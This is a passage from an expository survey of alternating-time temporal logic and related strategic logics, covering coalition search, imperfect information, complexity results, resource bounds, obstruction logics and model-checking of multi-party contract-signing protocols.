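Hausmann and colleagues developed COOL, and Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli developed ATL*AS. ATL* allows more complicated goals than ATL, such as "from some point on, the server stays compromised forever", but the worst-case time for checking them grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power of 2^n. The basic negative specification, ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad*, belongs to plain ATL, so checking it doesn't require this much time.

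The tools have improved for those who do need ATL*. Before ATL*AS, the main option was a version of MCMAS for a more general logic. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared the two on a scheduling problem with six processes, whose model had only 257 states. The MCMAS version took nearly 17 hours, and ATL*AS took 21 seconds.

For requirements that limit the probability of harm, PRISM-games can check whether C has a strategy, possibly randomised, that makes the probability of a bad state greater than some bound θ. A standard way to compute such probabilities is a numerical version of the backward loop. Each bad state starts with the number 1 and every other state with 0. In each round, a state's new number is the value of a one-step game in which C tries to make the next state's number high and the others try to make it low. In TWO DOORS, *inside* gets the number 1 in the first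 round. In the second, *outside* gets 1/2, the chance of success for an intruder who tosses a coin.

These numbers approach the true value from below, so stopping early can make an unsafe system appear safe. In the version with unlimited tries, the number for *outside* keeps rising toward the true value of 1 but never reaches it. Someone who stopped the computation at 3/4 would wrongly conclude that the building meets a limit of 0.8. A safe check also needs an upper bound on the true value.

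### Searching for the coalition

With these tools, the user normally has to name the coalition in the formula. *Coalition Alternating-time Temporal Logic*, by Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, extends ATL with operators that leave the coalition unspecified. One of them, ⟨⟨≤n⟩⟩, means that some coalition of at most n agents can enforce the goal. Others are limited to coalitions that include certain agents, or that include some and exclude others.

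This makes limits on collusion shorter to write. In a company with ten agents, ¬⟨⟨≤3⟩⟩F *bad* means that no coalition of up to three can force a bad state. In ordinary ATL the same requirement takes 176 formulas, one for each such coalition. Catta and colleagues prove that every formula in their logic can be expanded into ordinary ATL in this way, so the logic is no more expressive than ATL, but its formulas can be exponentially shorter.

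There is also an operator for "some coalition of at least n agents", but it is of little use in security. Catta and colleagues point out that it means the same as ⟨⟨N⟩⟩ whatever n is, because adding members to a coalition never takes away any of its powers.

Their program generates every coalition that fits the user's conditions and runs MCMAS on each in turn. They tested it on a railroad crossing with several trains and one controller, looking for coalitions that can get a train into the gate. With ten trains, there are 11 agents and 2,048 coalitions. The program took 382 seconds and found 1,023 coalitions that succeed, each consisting of the controller and at least one train.

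The laws from the previous section would have made most of this work unnecessary. When Catta and colleagues limited the search to two agents, it took 12 seconds and found ten coalitions, each consisting of the controller and one train. Another 1,013 coalitions contain at least one of these pairs, so they can get a train in too. The remaining coalitions are the controller alone and those without the controller. Checking that the controller alone and all ten trains together both fail rules these out, so twelve checks are enough for all 2,048 coalitions.

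A security engineer would enter the bad state as the goal and hope that the program finds no coalition that can force it. This case is slow because the program has to go through the whole list of coalitions. In the experiment with ten trains, the program took about 5 seconds, but that was when it could stop at the first successful coalition.

### From the model to the system

A model checker's proof applies only to the model, which may be wrong. Even specialists make such mistakes: Heim and Dimitrova discarded the hand-made translations of test problems that other researchers had used, because some contained serious errors, including assumptions that could never be true. These errors are easy to miss because when the assumptions can never hold, any requirement of the form "if the assumptions hold, no bad state occurs" is trivially true. The checker then reports success with a valid certificate,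 even though the model doesn't match the intended problem.

Mistakes about who can do what are more common, and their effects differ. If the model leaves out one of C's real actions, as with the stolen password, C may be able to force a bad state in the system but not in the model. The same can happen if the model gives the others a reply they don't have. Giving C an action it doesn't have, or leaving out one of the others' replies, can only cause false alarms. A modeller who is unsure about an action should therefore give it to C but not to the others.

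The other agents may also be able to block a coalition once but not for ever. At the crossing, the train cannot force its way into the gate because the controller can deny every request. Alur and colleagues consider a fair controller, which must sometimes grant the request if the train keeps asking for ever. The train can then force its entry by asking again after every refusal. A timetable might impose this obligation on a real controller, and a model that leaves it out gives the wrong answer. Checking also becomes harder with fairness assumptions of this kind; the problem is then PSPACE-complete.

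Assumptions can also be true nearly all the time. Suppose a power company has proved that if no line ever fails, the other agents cannot force a blackout. Once a line fails, even for a minute, the proof no longer guarantees anything. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) addresses this by grading whether a condition holds always, at all but finitely many moments, infinitely often, at least once, or never. A small violation of the assumptions must then cause at most a small violation of the guarantee. If the lines fail only finitely many times, the power may go out only finitely many times. The paper proves that checking the robust version of ATL is still PTIME-complete.

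This works well for temporary harms, such as a power cut. It helps much less with permanent ones, like the breach in TWO DOORS, where a single lapse by the guard is enough and things never return to normal.

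## What changes when the coalition has limited knowledge, memory or means?

Assuming that a coalition is weak makes a negative specification easier to satisfy. The requirement ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad* is true if every strategy of C can fail, so removing strategies from C can turn it from false to true but never from true to false. The algorithm in the previous section lets C use every strategy, including those that depend on facts C cannot observe, which can cause false alarms. But limiting C in ways that real attackers are not limited can hide an attack, so a modeller needs good reason to believe that a limit is real before adding it.

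Limits on the agents outside C make no difference to this requirement, because it takes account of everything they might do, including things they would do only by luck. The stronger requirement, ⟨⟨N∖C⟩⟩G ¬*bad*, is that the outsiders have a strategy to prevent the bad state. Limits on the outsiders therefore make it harder to satisfy, while limits on C make no difference.

### Strategies that an agent can carry out

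Suppose a guard sets a vault's code to 0 or 1. Later, an intruder who hasn't seen the code types a digit. The right digit opens the vault, and the wrong one sets off an alarm and ends the attempt. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, uses this example and names it after the logician Pierre-Yves Schobbens. The model has five states: *start*, *code 0*, *code 1*, *open* and *alarm*.

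In ordinary ATL, the intruder can force the vault open from *start* by typing 0 at *code 0* and 1 at *code 1*. A real intruder can't follow this strategy, because the two states look the same from the keypad.

To express this, the model needs one more part. For each agent a, it lists the pairs of states that a cannot tell apart, written s ~ₐ s′. A strategy σ for agent a is uniform if

> σ(s) = σ(s′) whenever s ~ₐ s′.

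An agent must have the same actions available in any two states it can't tell apart, since otherwise the available actions would reveal the difference. If the strategy may depend on the past, the same condition applies to histories. Two histories look the same to an agent if they have the same length and the agent can't tell their states apart at any position.

Under a uniform strategy, the intruder must type the same digit at *code 0* and *code 1*. Either digit fails if the guard chose the other, so ¬⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩F *open* is true at *start* when strategies must be uniform.

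The guard can't prevent the vault from opening either, because the intruder may type whichever digit the guard picks. As in TWO DOORS, where an intruder and a guard choose doors at the same moment, neither player can force the outcome they want. Here they move in turn, but the intruder can't see the guard's move, so the proof that turn-based games are determined doesn't apply.

Each coalition member's strategy has to be uniform for that member, so members can't share information unless the model includes actions for doing so. One of Jamroga's examples involves a safe. Suppose its code has three binary digits, and three thieves in different places must each send one of them at the same moment. The first and third thieves know their own digits. The second knows only whether their digit matches each neighbour's, so they can't tell 000 from 111 and can't be sure which digit to send. A phone call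 from either of the others would tell them which.

A requirement about colluding attackers should normally assume that they can communicate. The modeller can do this by pooling the members' knowledge, so that two states look the same to the coalition only if no member can tell them apart. Jamroga notes that such a coalition is in effect a single agent. Pooling adds to the thieves' strategies, so if they can't open the safe with pooled knowledge, they can't open it with only their individual knowledge.

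### Which ability should a requirement deny?

Suppose the guard has set the code to 0 and gone to lunch. The plan "type 0" is uniform and will certainly open the vault, but the intruder doesn't know that it's the right plan, because for all they know the code is 1. There are two ways to describe what the intruder can do:

- Objective ability: some uniform strategy works from the actual state.
- Subjective ability: some uniform strategy works from every state that the agent considers possible.

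The intruder has the first but not the second. In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes describe an intermediate case, in which an agent knows that a winning strategy exists but not which one it is. The intruder is in this position once the guard has set the code, since one of the two digits must work. Before that, the intruder has no winning uniform strategy, but only has to wait a moment to get one "magically", as Jamroga and Ågotnes put it.

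A security requirement that only denies an intruder subjective ability isn't enough. An intruder without subjective ability doesn't know how to get in, but can still try a plan without knowing that it will work, or get the plan from someone else. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company that hires consultants to work out its strategy. The company only has to be able to carry the strategy out, and the same is true of an intruder with an informant.

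Under subjective ability, a bad state may also be possible even when N, the coalition of all agents, lacks the ability to force it. The usual definition requires every member of a coalition to know that the plan works. At *code 0* the intruder doesn't know this, so the guard and the intruder together lack the subjective ability to open the vault. The formula ¬⟨⟨N⟩⟩F *open* is then true even though the vault may open at the next step. With objective ability, as Jamroga notes, ¬⟨⟨N⟩⟩F *bad* still means that the bad state is impossible.

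Denying objective ability is too strict once someone has chosen the secret. Some code always opens the vault, so every combination lock would fail. The requirement should instead apply at *start*, before the guard chooses. The two kinds of ability coincide there because the intruder knows that the play is at *start*. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016) point out in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* that this holds for simple goals whenever the agents know the current state. If a model begins with the secret already chosen, the modeller can add an earlier state in which an outside agent chooses it.

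A requirement that applies only at *start* can miss a later leak. Suppose the guard sometimes leaves a note of the code on the desk. The intruder still can't force the vault open from *start*, because the guard may not leave a note, but an intruder who finds one knows what to type. To rule this out, the designer can add a second requirement that the intruder lacks the subjective ability to open the vault at every point of every play. This requirement should deny subjective rather than objective ability, because the intruder gains objective ability as soon as the guard sets any code.

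Neither requirement limits the chance of a lucky guess. An intruder who guesses at random opens the one-digit vault half the time. Jamroga suggests that a realistic code would have about 20 binary digits, which a random guess would match with probability 1 in 1,048,576. Both vaults satisfy both requirements, so the designer also needs a bound on the probability of a breach.

### What memory adds

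An agent with perfect recall remembers everything it has observed, while a memoryless agent chooses its action based only on what it observes now. With full information, the difference doesn't matter for the basic specification. Jamroga notes that ATL formulas then have the same truth values for both kinds of agent, because an agent who sees the whole current state doesn't need to know how the play got there.

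When information is limited, whether a requirement holds can depend on memory. Suppose the vault has no alarm and the intruder can try again after a wrong digit. A memoryless intruder sees the same keypad each time, so under a uniform strategy they must type the same digit forever, which fails if the code is the other digit. An intruder with memory can type 0 and then 1, and is certain to get in. The requirement ¬⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩F *open* therefore holds for a memoryless intruder but not for one with memory.

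Human attackers can remember what they have tried, or write it down, so it is rarely safe to assume that they are memoryless. The assumption is more plausible for a simple device that reacts only to its current input. A modeller can also store the relevant memories in the state, for example by recording which digits the intruder has typed. A memoryless strategy can then use them, but the model gets larger and the modeller has to decide in advance what to record.

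### Why checking becomes harder

The full-information algorithm works backwards from the bad states and considers each state separately. In the vault, it adds *code 0* because typing 0 works there, then *code 1* because typing 1 works there, and then *start*. It never checks whether one uniform strategy works at both code states. With limited knowledge, a choice at one state fixes the choice at every state that looks the same, perhaps in a distant part of the model, so the computer has to consider whole strategies.

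Schobbens showed that this makes the problem NP-hard, even for a single memoryless agent who wants to reach some state. The proof turns a logical puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to find truth values for x and y that make a formula true, such as

> (x or y) and (not-x or y).

The agent goes through the bracketed clauses in order. At each x or y, it declares the variable true or false. If this makes the clause true, the agent moves to the next clause. Otherwise, it moves to the next variable in the same clause. The agent loses if it runs out of variables in a clause and wins if it gets through every clause. It can't distinguish between the states where it chooses a value for x, so a uniform strategy has to give x the same value each time. The agent can therefore force a win exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Here, declaring both variables true works because x satisfies the first clause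 and, after not-x fails in the second, y satisfies it.

If winning this game counts as the bad state, the negative specification holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A computer can still confirm an attack quickly by testing the given strategy. But the previous section's certificates that a coalition can't force a bad state no longer cover every case, because the safe replies may have to depend on which uniform strategy the coalition uses. Short, easily checked proofs of inability exist for all cases only if the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which is an open question.

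The table gives the complexity of checking ATL formulas in models that list every state and transition, as Jamroga reports it.

| What the coalition sees and remembers | Complexity of checking |
|---|---|
| Everything, with or without memory | PTIME-complete |
| Part of the state, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Part of the state, perfect recall, one member | EXPTIME-complete |
| Part of the state, perfect recall, several members | undecidable |

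A problem is in Δ₂ᴾ if an algorithm could solve it in polynomial time using a subroutine that instantly answers any question in NP. Jamroga reports that even checking what a coalition can force at the next step is NP-hard for three members, though it takes polynomial time for one or two.

The first two rows reverse their order of difficulty when engineers describe the model by a short program for each agent. Checking is then EXPTIME-complete with full information but only PSPACE-complete for memoryless agents with limited information. One reason is that agents who see less have far fewer possible strategies to check.

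The last row means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every model and formula. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this by building games that simulate Turing machines, the idealized computers also used to prove that the spread of access rights is undecidable. In Jamroga's summary of the proof, two agents together reproduce the machine's computation. One maintains the tape to the left of the machine's head, and the other maintains the tape to the right. They can continue the computation correctly forever if and only if the machine never halts.

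For a single agent, a computer can track the set of states the agent considers possible. A finite model has only finitely many such sets, so the problem becomes a larger game with full information. With two agents, the best action for one may depend on what the other has seen, on what the other thinks the first has seen, and so on. These layers can keep growing as play continues.

If a coalition can force a bad state in a finite model, it can do so within some fixed number of steps. A search through longer and longer plans will therefore eventually find the attack. But if the search hasn't found one yet, the engineer can't tell whether the system is safe or the attack is longer than the plans searched.

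Some restrictions on who sees what make the problem decidable again. Berthon, Maubert and Murano prove this for hierarchical observation in *Decidability results for ATL∗ with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018). Under hierarchical observation, the agents are ranked and each sees at least as much as the one below. For example, every officer in a command centre might also see the screens of lower ranks.

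*Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* covers systems in which anything an outsider reveals to one member of a coalition is visible to all its members, though they may start with different private information. The paper applies this to terrorist fraud, an attack on a protocol in which a reader checks that an identity card is physically close. The card's distant owner helps an accomplice near the reader pass the check.

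This kind of sharing is also a cautious assumption about attackers. An engineer who isn't sure whether two colluders can pass messages during an attack can assume they have the shared view, because if they can't force the bad state with that view, they can't force it with less information.

### Two bounds on what a coalition can do

Assuming that the coalition has full information is more cautious still, and it makes the fast algorithm usable again. If C can't force a bad state even when it sees everything, then it can't force one with a limited view, whatever its memory, so the requirement holds. If C can force the bad state with full information, the result may be a false alarm, as it is for the vault. Full information allows the coalition "to make lucky guesses along the way", as Jamroga and colleagues put it.

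Confirming that an alarm is real requires a lower bound, which is a test that C passes only if it can force the bad state with a uniform strategy. One candidate is the backward loop, changed so that each step must use an action that works from every state that looks the same. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) found that this test was far faster than exact checking, but that its answers showed no correlation with what the agents could do.

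One of Jamroga's examples shows how this loop can miss an ability. A married man is drinking in a pub and wants to get back to his wife. He has to finish drinking first, and by then he will be too confused to remember whether she has left him. His plan to finish and go home would work, but halfway through he could no longer work out that it leads to his wife. Under the loop, he must be able to work this out afresh at every step, so the result is that he can't get back to her. An attacker with a written copy of the plan could still follow it.

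The loop can also report an ability that a coalition doesn't have. Jamroga and colleagues repaired it by changing what counts as a single step, so that the new version gives a true lower bound. Together, the two bounds allow three conclusions:

| With full information, C | The lower bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| cannot force the bad state | is not needed | the requirement holds |
| can force it | confirms that C can force it | the requirement fails |
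| can force it | does not confirm it | undecided |

In the experiments of *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), the two bounds always agreed, so the third case never came up. This is encouraging for systems like the ones tested, but the bounds can't agree when security depends on a secret. The vault is secure only because the intruder doesn't know the code. With full information the intruder always gets in, so the upper bound can't rule out an attack, and a correct lower bound can't confirm an attack that doesn't exist. The vault therefore falls into the third case. The two bounds can show that a requirement holds only if it would still hold with nothing kept secret.

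### Smaller models

Another approach is to shrink the model. Three-valued abstraction does this by merging many states into a few, and it evaluates each formula as true, false or unknown. Suppose a counter starts between 1 and a million, and zero is the bad state. At each step, C can lower the counter by 1 and the other agents can simultaneously raise it by 1. The modeller merges all the positive values into one state, *positive*. Whatever C does, the others can keep the counter in *positive* by raising it. The merged model therefore shows that C can't force the bad state from any of the million starting values.

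If the others can't raise the counter, the merged model gives the answer "unknown", because lowering a positive number may lead to zero or to another positive number. C reaches zero at once if every doubtful case goes in its favour, but never if they all go against it. The modeller then has to split *positive* into smaller groups and try again. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) applies the method to Strategy Logic, which can express more than ATL because its formulas refer to strategies directly.

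Assume-guarantee reasoning checks one part of the system at a time. It replaces the rest with a simpler model, called the assumption, which allows everything the rest can do and possibly more. A strategy that works against the assumption therefore also works in the full system. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) gives two such schemes for agents with limited information, whereas earlier rules for ATL assumed full information.

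Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga (2022), in *STV+AGR*, built such a method into a tool that also generates the assumptions automatically. They tested it on a small election in which a coercer can punish voters. They checked whether one voter can ensure that the coercer never punishes her unless she has already voted for candidate 1.

| Voters | States in the full model | States in the model with the assumption | Time with the assumption |
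|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 161 | under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 12,167 | 1,127 | under 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | about 279,000 | 7,889 | 0.8 seconds |
| 5 | too many to store | about 55,200 | 11 seconds |

With four voters, the tool built the full model but ran out of memory when checking it. The assumption only postpones this problem, because each extra voter still makes the smaller model about seven times larger.

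This method can prove that an agent can do something, but not that it can't, because the stand-in may be more hostile than the real system. It can still establish a negative specification indirectly, by showing that the agents outside C have a uniform strategy that keeps the bad state from ever occurring. C then can't force that state, for the same reason as with full information.

### Budgets and simple plans

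An attacker may know what to do but be unable to afford it. Logics of resource-bounded ability give every action a cost. With the limit written inside the brackets, the negative specification becomes

> ¬⟨⟨C | cost ≤ b⟩⟩F *bad*.

It means that C has no strategy that is certain to reach a bad state while spending at most b in total.

Suppose the vault has one decimal digit instead of a binary one, allows any number of tries, and charges the intruder $1,000 in equipment for each. An intruder with memory can try all ten digits for $10,000, so the requirement fails for b = $10,000. It holds for b = $9,000, because the code may be the one digit the intruder can't afford to try. But an intruder who spends $9,000 trying nine different digits at random gets in 90% of the time. The smallest budget that guarantees success can be far above the budget that makes an attack worthwhile. A designer who relies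 on b must also consider that attackers may find a sponsor or cheaper equipment.

Natural strategies limit how complicated a plan can be. Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano introduced them in 2017 as lists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take that action". The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. The complexity of a strategy is the total length of its conditions, and the corresponding requirement is

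> ¬⟨⟨C | complexity ≤ k⟩⟩F *bad*.

Suppose a guard leaves the binary code on a screen that the intruder can see. The plan "if the screen shows 1, type 1; otherwise, type 0" opens the vault. If "the screen shows 1" and "otherwise" each count as one symbol, the plan has complexity 2. A plan of complexity 1 has a single rule, so the intruder types the same digit whatever the screen shows and may get it wrong. The requirement is therefore true for k = 1, even though the vault is not secure, and false for k = 2.

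A limit on a plan's complexity is hard to justify for attackers, who can let a computer follow the plan. It makes more sense for the people who have to prevent the harm. If an operator can avert an accident only by following a plan with 300 conditions, the accident is preventable in the ordinary sense but perhaps not in practice. Requiring the operator to have a plan of complexity at most k is stricter when k is small, so a small k errs on the side of safety.

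### Defenders who disable actions

The limits so far are assumptions the designer makes about the attackers. A designer can also create limits by letting a defender disable some of the attackers' actions during play, for example by changing a firewall's rules. Obstruction logics model this kind of defence. In the first, Obstruction Logic (2023), one attacker moves along the arrows of a graph while a defender temporarily removes some of them. Each arrow has a weight, and the arrows removed at each step can have a total weight of at most n.

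Catta, Leneutre and colleagues (2024), in *Obstruction Alternating-time Temporal Logic*, extend the idea to several agents who act at the same moment. The defender now disables combinations of their actions, though never all the combinations available at a state. For a coalition C of attackers, the formula ⟦C⟧ⁿ G ¬*bad* means:

> The defender can disable combinations of actions, at a cost of at most n per step, so that every strategy still available to C allows at least one play that never reaches a bad state.

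This is a negative specification with a defender added. If n = 0, the defender can't disable anything, and the formula means the same as ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad*.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob want to attack a wireless network. They succeed if each has taken over a particular server and David, an innocent user, has obtained a particular resource. Blocking a combination of the three users' actions has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 for the defender. The smallest n for which Alice and Bob can't force their attack is 3. The defender uses all 3 at the start to block the combination in which David requests the resource while Alice and Bob do nothing. As with the basic specification, the attack may still succeed if David happens to help.

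Catta, Leneutre and colleagues (2025), in *Coalition Obstruction Temporal Logic*, replace the single defender with a team. Each defender has a set of actions at every state, including doing nothing at no cost, and the defenders' actions together determine which arrows out of the current state disappear for that step. For a coalition D of defenders, the formula ⟨⟨D⟩⟩ⁿ G ¬*bad* means:

> D has a strategy that costs at most n at each step and leaves only plays that never reach a bad state, whatever the other defenders do.

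This is a form of preventability because every remaining play must be safe. It guarantees more than the 2024 formula, which requires only one safe play against each of the attackers' strategies.

The worked example has three computer networks. Company 1 runs an office network, which security team 1 protects, and an industrial control system, which team 2 protects. Company 2 runs the third network, which team 3 protects. The attacker's target is a server on this third network. Engineers use secure connections between the control system and each of the other two networks. The attacker can break into the office network or Company 2's network, steal the credentials for the control system, and attack the server from there.

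| Step | Route through company 1 | Route through company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the network | nobody can afford to block it | nobody can afford to block it |
| Steal credentials for the control system | team 1 can block it | team 3 can block it |
| Attack the server | team 2 can block one of two methods | team 2 can block one of two methods |

Teams 1 and 2 can't protect the server, because the attacker can go through company 2 and use the method that team 2 can't block. Teams 1 and 3 can protect it by blocking credential theft on both routes, but they work for different companies and have to cooperate. Team 2's help is neither necessary nor sufficient, even though every attack has to pass through its network.

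Checking the logic is PTIME-complete. The algorithm for "always" works in rounds, like the loop for preventability in the previous section. It removes a state if the defenders lack the means to cut every arrow from it that leads out of the remaining set. The printed version needs a small correction. It keeps a state only if at least one arrow remains, although by the paper's definitions an attacker with nowhere to go has failed. In the example, the defence works by leaving the attacker stuck, so the printed algorithm would reject it. Dropping that condition for "always" formulas fixes this.

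The budget n applies to each step separately, so a team with n = 3 can use 3 at every step forever. This suits effects such as slower service while a system reconfigures itself, but not a fixed sum of money, which would run out.

The example also assumes that each team can detect attacks on its own network. If they can't, the defenders need uniform strategies, and checking becomes harder. The problem is undecidable for defenders with perfect recall, and solvable in polynomial time with an NP subroutine for memoryless ones. The 2024 paper gives similar results for a single defender. As the worst case, it recommends assuming that the defender has limited information and no memory, while the attackers see and remember everything. Checking this case also takes only polynomial time with an NP subroutine.

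A uniform defence can have much greater drawbacks than the same defence with full information. If team 1 can't tell whether an attacker is inside its network, it has to treat both situations alike. It must either block the connection to the control system all the time, even when its own engineers need it, or leave it open to the attacker.

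## How have contract-signing and voting protocols been specified and checked this way?

When two people sign a contract over a network, one has to send a signature first, and the other may keep it and send nothing back. Researchers have used ATL to state what a signing protocol must prevent, and they have found errors in published protocols with the model checker MOCHA. Others have written similar formulas for elections, where the danger is that someone can buy or coerce votes.

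### Signing a contract over a network

One remedy is a trusted third party, T, that collects every signature and then distributes them, but T becomes a bottleneck if it has to handle every contract. In *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing*, Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov (2005) examine "optimistic" protocols, in which T acts only when something goes wrong.

In a typical optimistic protocol, the signers first exchange promises to sign and then exchange signatures. A signer who stops receiving messages can contact the trusted third party, T. If some promises are missing, the signer asks T to abort, and T replies with a signed statement that the exchange is cancelled. A signer who has a promise from everyone else can ask T to complete the contract, and T converts the promises into signatures. With three or more signers, T must sometimes overturn an earlier abort, because a dishonest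 signer may have asked for the abort and then kept collecting promises.

This is a game because each signer can choose to send a message, wait, stop or contact T, and the result depends on what the others do. The lecture slides *Game-Based Verification of Contract Signing Protocols* give T no choices, since its single strategy fixes its next action in every state. The slides also list three possible assumptions about the network. An unreliable channel may delay a message forever, a resilient channel eventually delivers every message but perhaps out of order, and an operational channel delivers at once. Optimistic protocols need resilient channels to and from T, since otherwise a signer who contacts T might never get an answer.

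### Fairness as one ability inside another

Let *a* mean "Bob has Alice's signature" and *b* mean "Alice has Bob's signature". A rule that *a* must never be true without *b* would be too strict, because signatures travel one at a time. If Alice sends hers first, there is a moment when only Bob has what he wants. This does her no harm as long as she can still get Bob's signature, from him or from T. The bad state is therefore one where she has lost that power:

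> *unfair* = *a* ∧ ¬⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F *b*

Alice's strategies here include only those that follow the protocol, which need not protect people who break it. Kremer and Raskin (2003) used MOCHA to check protocols for a closely related problem, the exchange of a message for a receipt. Their version of fairness, adapted to contracts, is

> ¬⟨⟨Bob, network⟩⟩F (*a* ∧ ¬⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F *b*).

In words, even if Bob controls the network, he has no strategy for reaching a state where he has Alice's signature and she can no longer get his. The formula nests one statement about ability inside another, so a model checker evaluates the inner one first. It finds the states from which Alice can force *b*, marks the remaining states where *a* holds as unfair, and then finds the states from which Bob and the network can force an unfair one.

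A network on Bob's side could withhold all of T's messages. Kähler, Küsters and Truderung (2007), in *Infinite State AMC-Model Checking for Cryptographic Protocols*, include the assumption that rules this out in the formula itself. Alice needs a strategy that yields *b* provided that each channel between her and T keeps delivering messages if it keeps having messages to deliver.

Chadha and colleagues use a different formula, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (*a* → ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F *b*). Under it, whenever Bob has Alice's signature, she can get his, so an unfair state is impossible. Melissen (2013), in *Game Theory and Logic for Non-repudiation Protocols and Attack Analysis*, recommends a third, under which Alice must be able to prevent unfair states. The three formulas match the three strengths of requirement described earlier: that a bad state be impossible, preventable or non-enforceable.

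One of Melissen's examples shows why the choice matters. Alice can send her signature, after which Bob is supposed to send his, or she can end the protocol without sending anything.

| Requirement | Formula | Melissen's example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | ¬⟨⟨N⟩⟩F *unfair* | fails |
| Preventable | ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩G ¬*unfair* | holds |
| Non-enforceable | ¬⟨⟨Bob, network⟩⟩F *unfair* | holds |

Alice can avoid an unfair state by ending the protocol, so the two weaker requirements hold. But if she wants the contract, she has to send her signature and hope that Bob replies, which is the problem the protocol was supposed to solve. The example also satisfies what Melissen calls effectiveness, ⟨⟨Alice, Bob⟩⟩F (*a* ∧ *b*), because the two can complete the exchange by cooperating. Alice therefore has a safe strategy and a different one that can lead to a contract, but no single strategy that does both.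 For someone who intends to sign, the formula of Chadha and colleagues is the most useful of the three. It still has to be combined with effectiveness, because a protocol in which nobody sends anything satisfies every version of fairness.

Melissen also objects that MOCHA lets players see the whole state. Suppose Bob gives T a secret bit along with his signature. T passes Alice's signature to Bob and then asks Alice for a bit, and she gets Bob's signature only if the two bits match. Kremer and Raskin's formula holds in MOCHA because Alice can send the right bit, even though she cannot know which one it is.

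In a second example, which has no guessing game, Alice must repeat a request if it reached T before Bob's message did, and must not repeat it otherwise, but she can't see which arrived first. To fix this, Melissen requires both uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in situations that look the same to the agent, and the preventable form of fairness. Uniform strategies alone are not enough because there may then be outcomes that neither side can force, as with the vault code in the previous section.

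### Searching for an unfair run

When an ATL formula fails, MOCHA usually can't produce a run that shows the fault, since the reason may lie in many runs together. Chadha and colleagues therefore looked for a property of single runs that would do the same work. Their candidate is

> ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (*Alice has stopped* → (*a* → *b*)).

This property is too weak on its own. Suppose Alice sends her signature, Bob should reply with his, and Alice may stop only after receiving it. If Bob quits without replying, Alice waits forever, and the property still holds because she never stops.

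The missing condition is timeliness, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F *Alice has stopped*, which requires that Alice always have a strategy for stopping. Chadha and colleagues prove that if a protocol is timely, the property of runs is equivalent to their strategic version of fairness. If Bob has Alice's signature, timeliness gives her a strategy for stopping, and the property of runs guarantees that she has his signature when she does. Conversely, if she could stop without Bob's signature while he had hers, she would be in an unfair state, because she receives nothing after stopping.

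Checking timeliness required the game logic, but once MOCHA had confirmed timeliness, an ordinary search for a bad run was enough to test fairness.

Chadha and colleagues examined two protocols for any number of signers, one by Juan Garay and Philip MacKenzie and one by Birgit Baum-Waidner and Michael Waidner. They described each signer in two versions, honest and dishonest. An honest signer sends a message only when the protocol prescribes it, while a dishonest signer may send it as soon as they have what they need to compose it, and may continue after they were supposed to stop. The models contain no cryptography, and the researchers decided by hand which messages a signer needs to compose another.

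The Garay–MacKenzie protocol grows quickly. With three signers, its main part has 20 messages and there are 14 different requests to complete the contract. With four, the numbers are 41 and 36. MOCHA found no unfairness for three signers, but for four it found attacks in which three signers cheat the other one. In one of them, signer 2 is the victim:

1. Signer 3 asks T to abort at the start, receives the abort, and carries on as though nothing had happened.
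2. Signer 1 asks T to complete the contract. T refuses and, following its rules, puts signer 2 on a list that affects how it judges later requests. Signer 1 carries on too.
3. Signers 3 and 4 stop sending promises to signer 2, who asks T to complete the contract. Because of the list, T refuses, and signer 2 has to stop with nothing.
4. Signer 4 makes the same request. This time T overturns the abort and hands over the full contract, including signer 2's signature.

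Chadha and colleagues had found one such attack by hand, through an error in the original proof of correctness, and MOCHA found seven more. It also found that only two dishonest signers can arrange for one honest signer to get every signature and the other to get none, although the dishonest signers don't get all the signatures themselves. MOCHA found no problem when only one signer was dishonest.

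The repair changed T's rules so that T overturns an abort exactly when it can infer that everyone who contacted it earlier has been dishonest. MOCHA found no errors in the revised protocol for three or four signers, but Aybek Mukhamedov and Mark Ryan later showed that it is unfair for five or more. The check for four signers was weak evidence about five because each signer's instructions change with the size of the group.

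Mukhamedov and Ryan designed a replacement. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues checked it for up to five signers in *Game-Based Verification of Multi-Party Contract Signing Protocols*. With five signers, MOCHA couldn't check fairness on the complete model, so they split the job into 16 smaller models, each with one signer who aborts first and one honest victim. They didn't need to model fewer than four dishonest signers because, as explained earlier, if a coalition can't force an outcome, no part of it can. Timeliness usually took minutes to check, while fairness could take days.

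Zhang and colleagues also checked a family of protocols that use far fewer messages. Four signers need 17, compared with 36 in Mukhamedov and Ryan's protocol. Sjouke Mauw, Saša Radomirović and Mohammad Torabi Dashti, who devised the family, describe each protocol by the order in which the signers send messages. They proved that a protocol resists attacks based on a chain of aborts exactly when a certain part of this order contains every arrangement of the signers, read from left to right with gaps allowed. For three signers, 3123123 meets this condition because it contains 1, 2, 3, as well as 3, 2, 1 and the other four arrangements.

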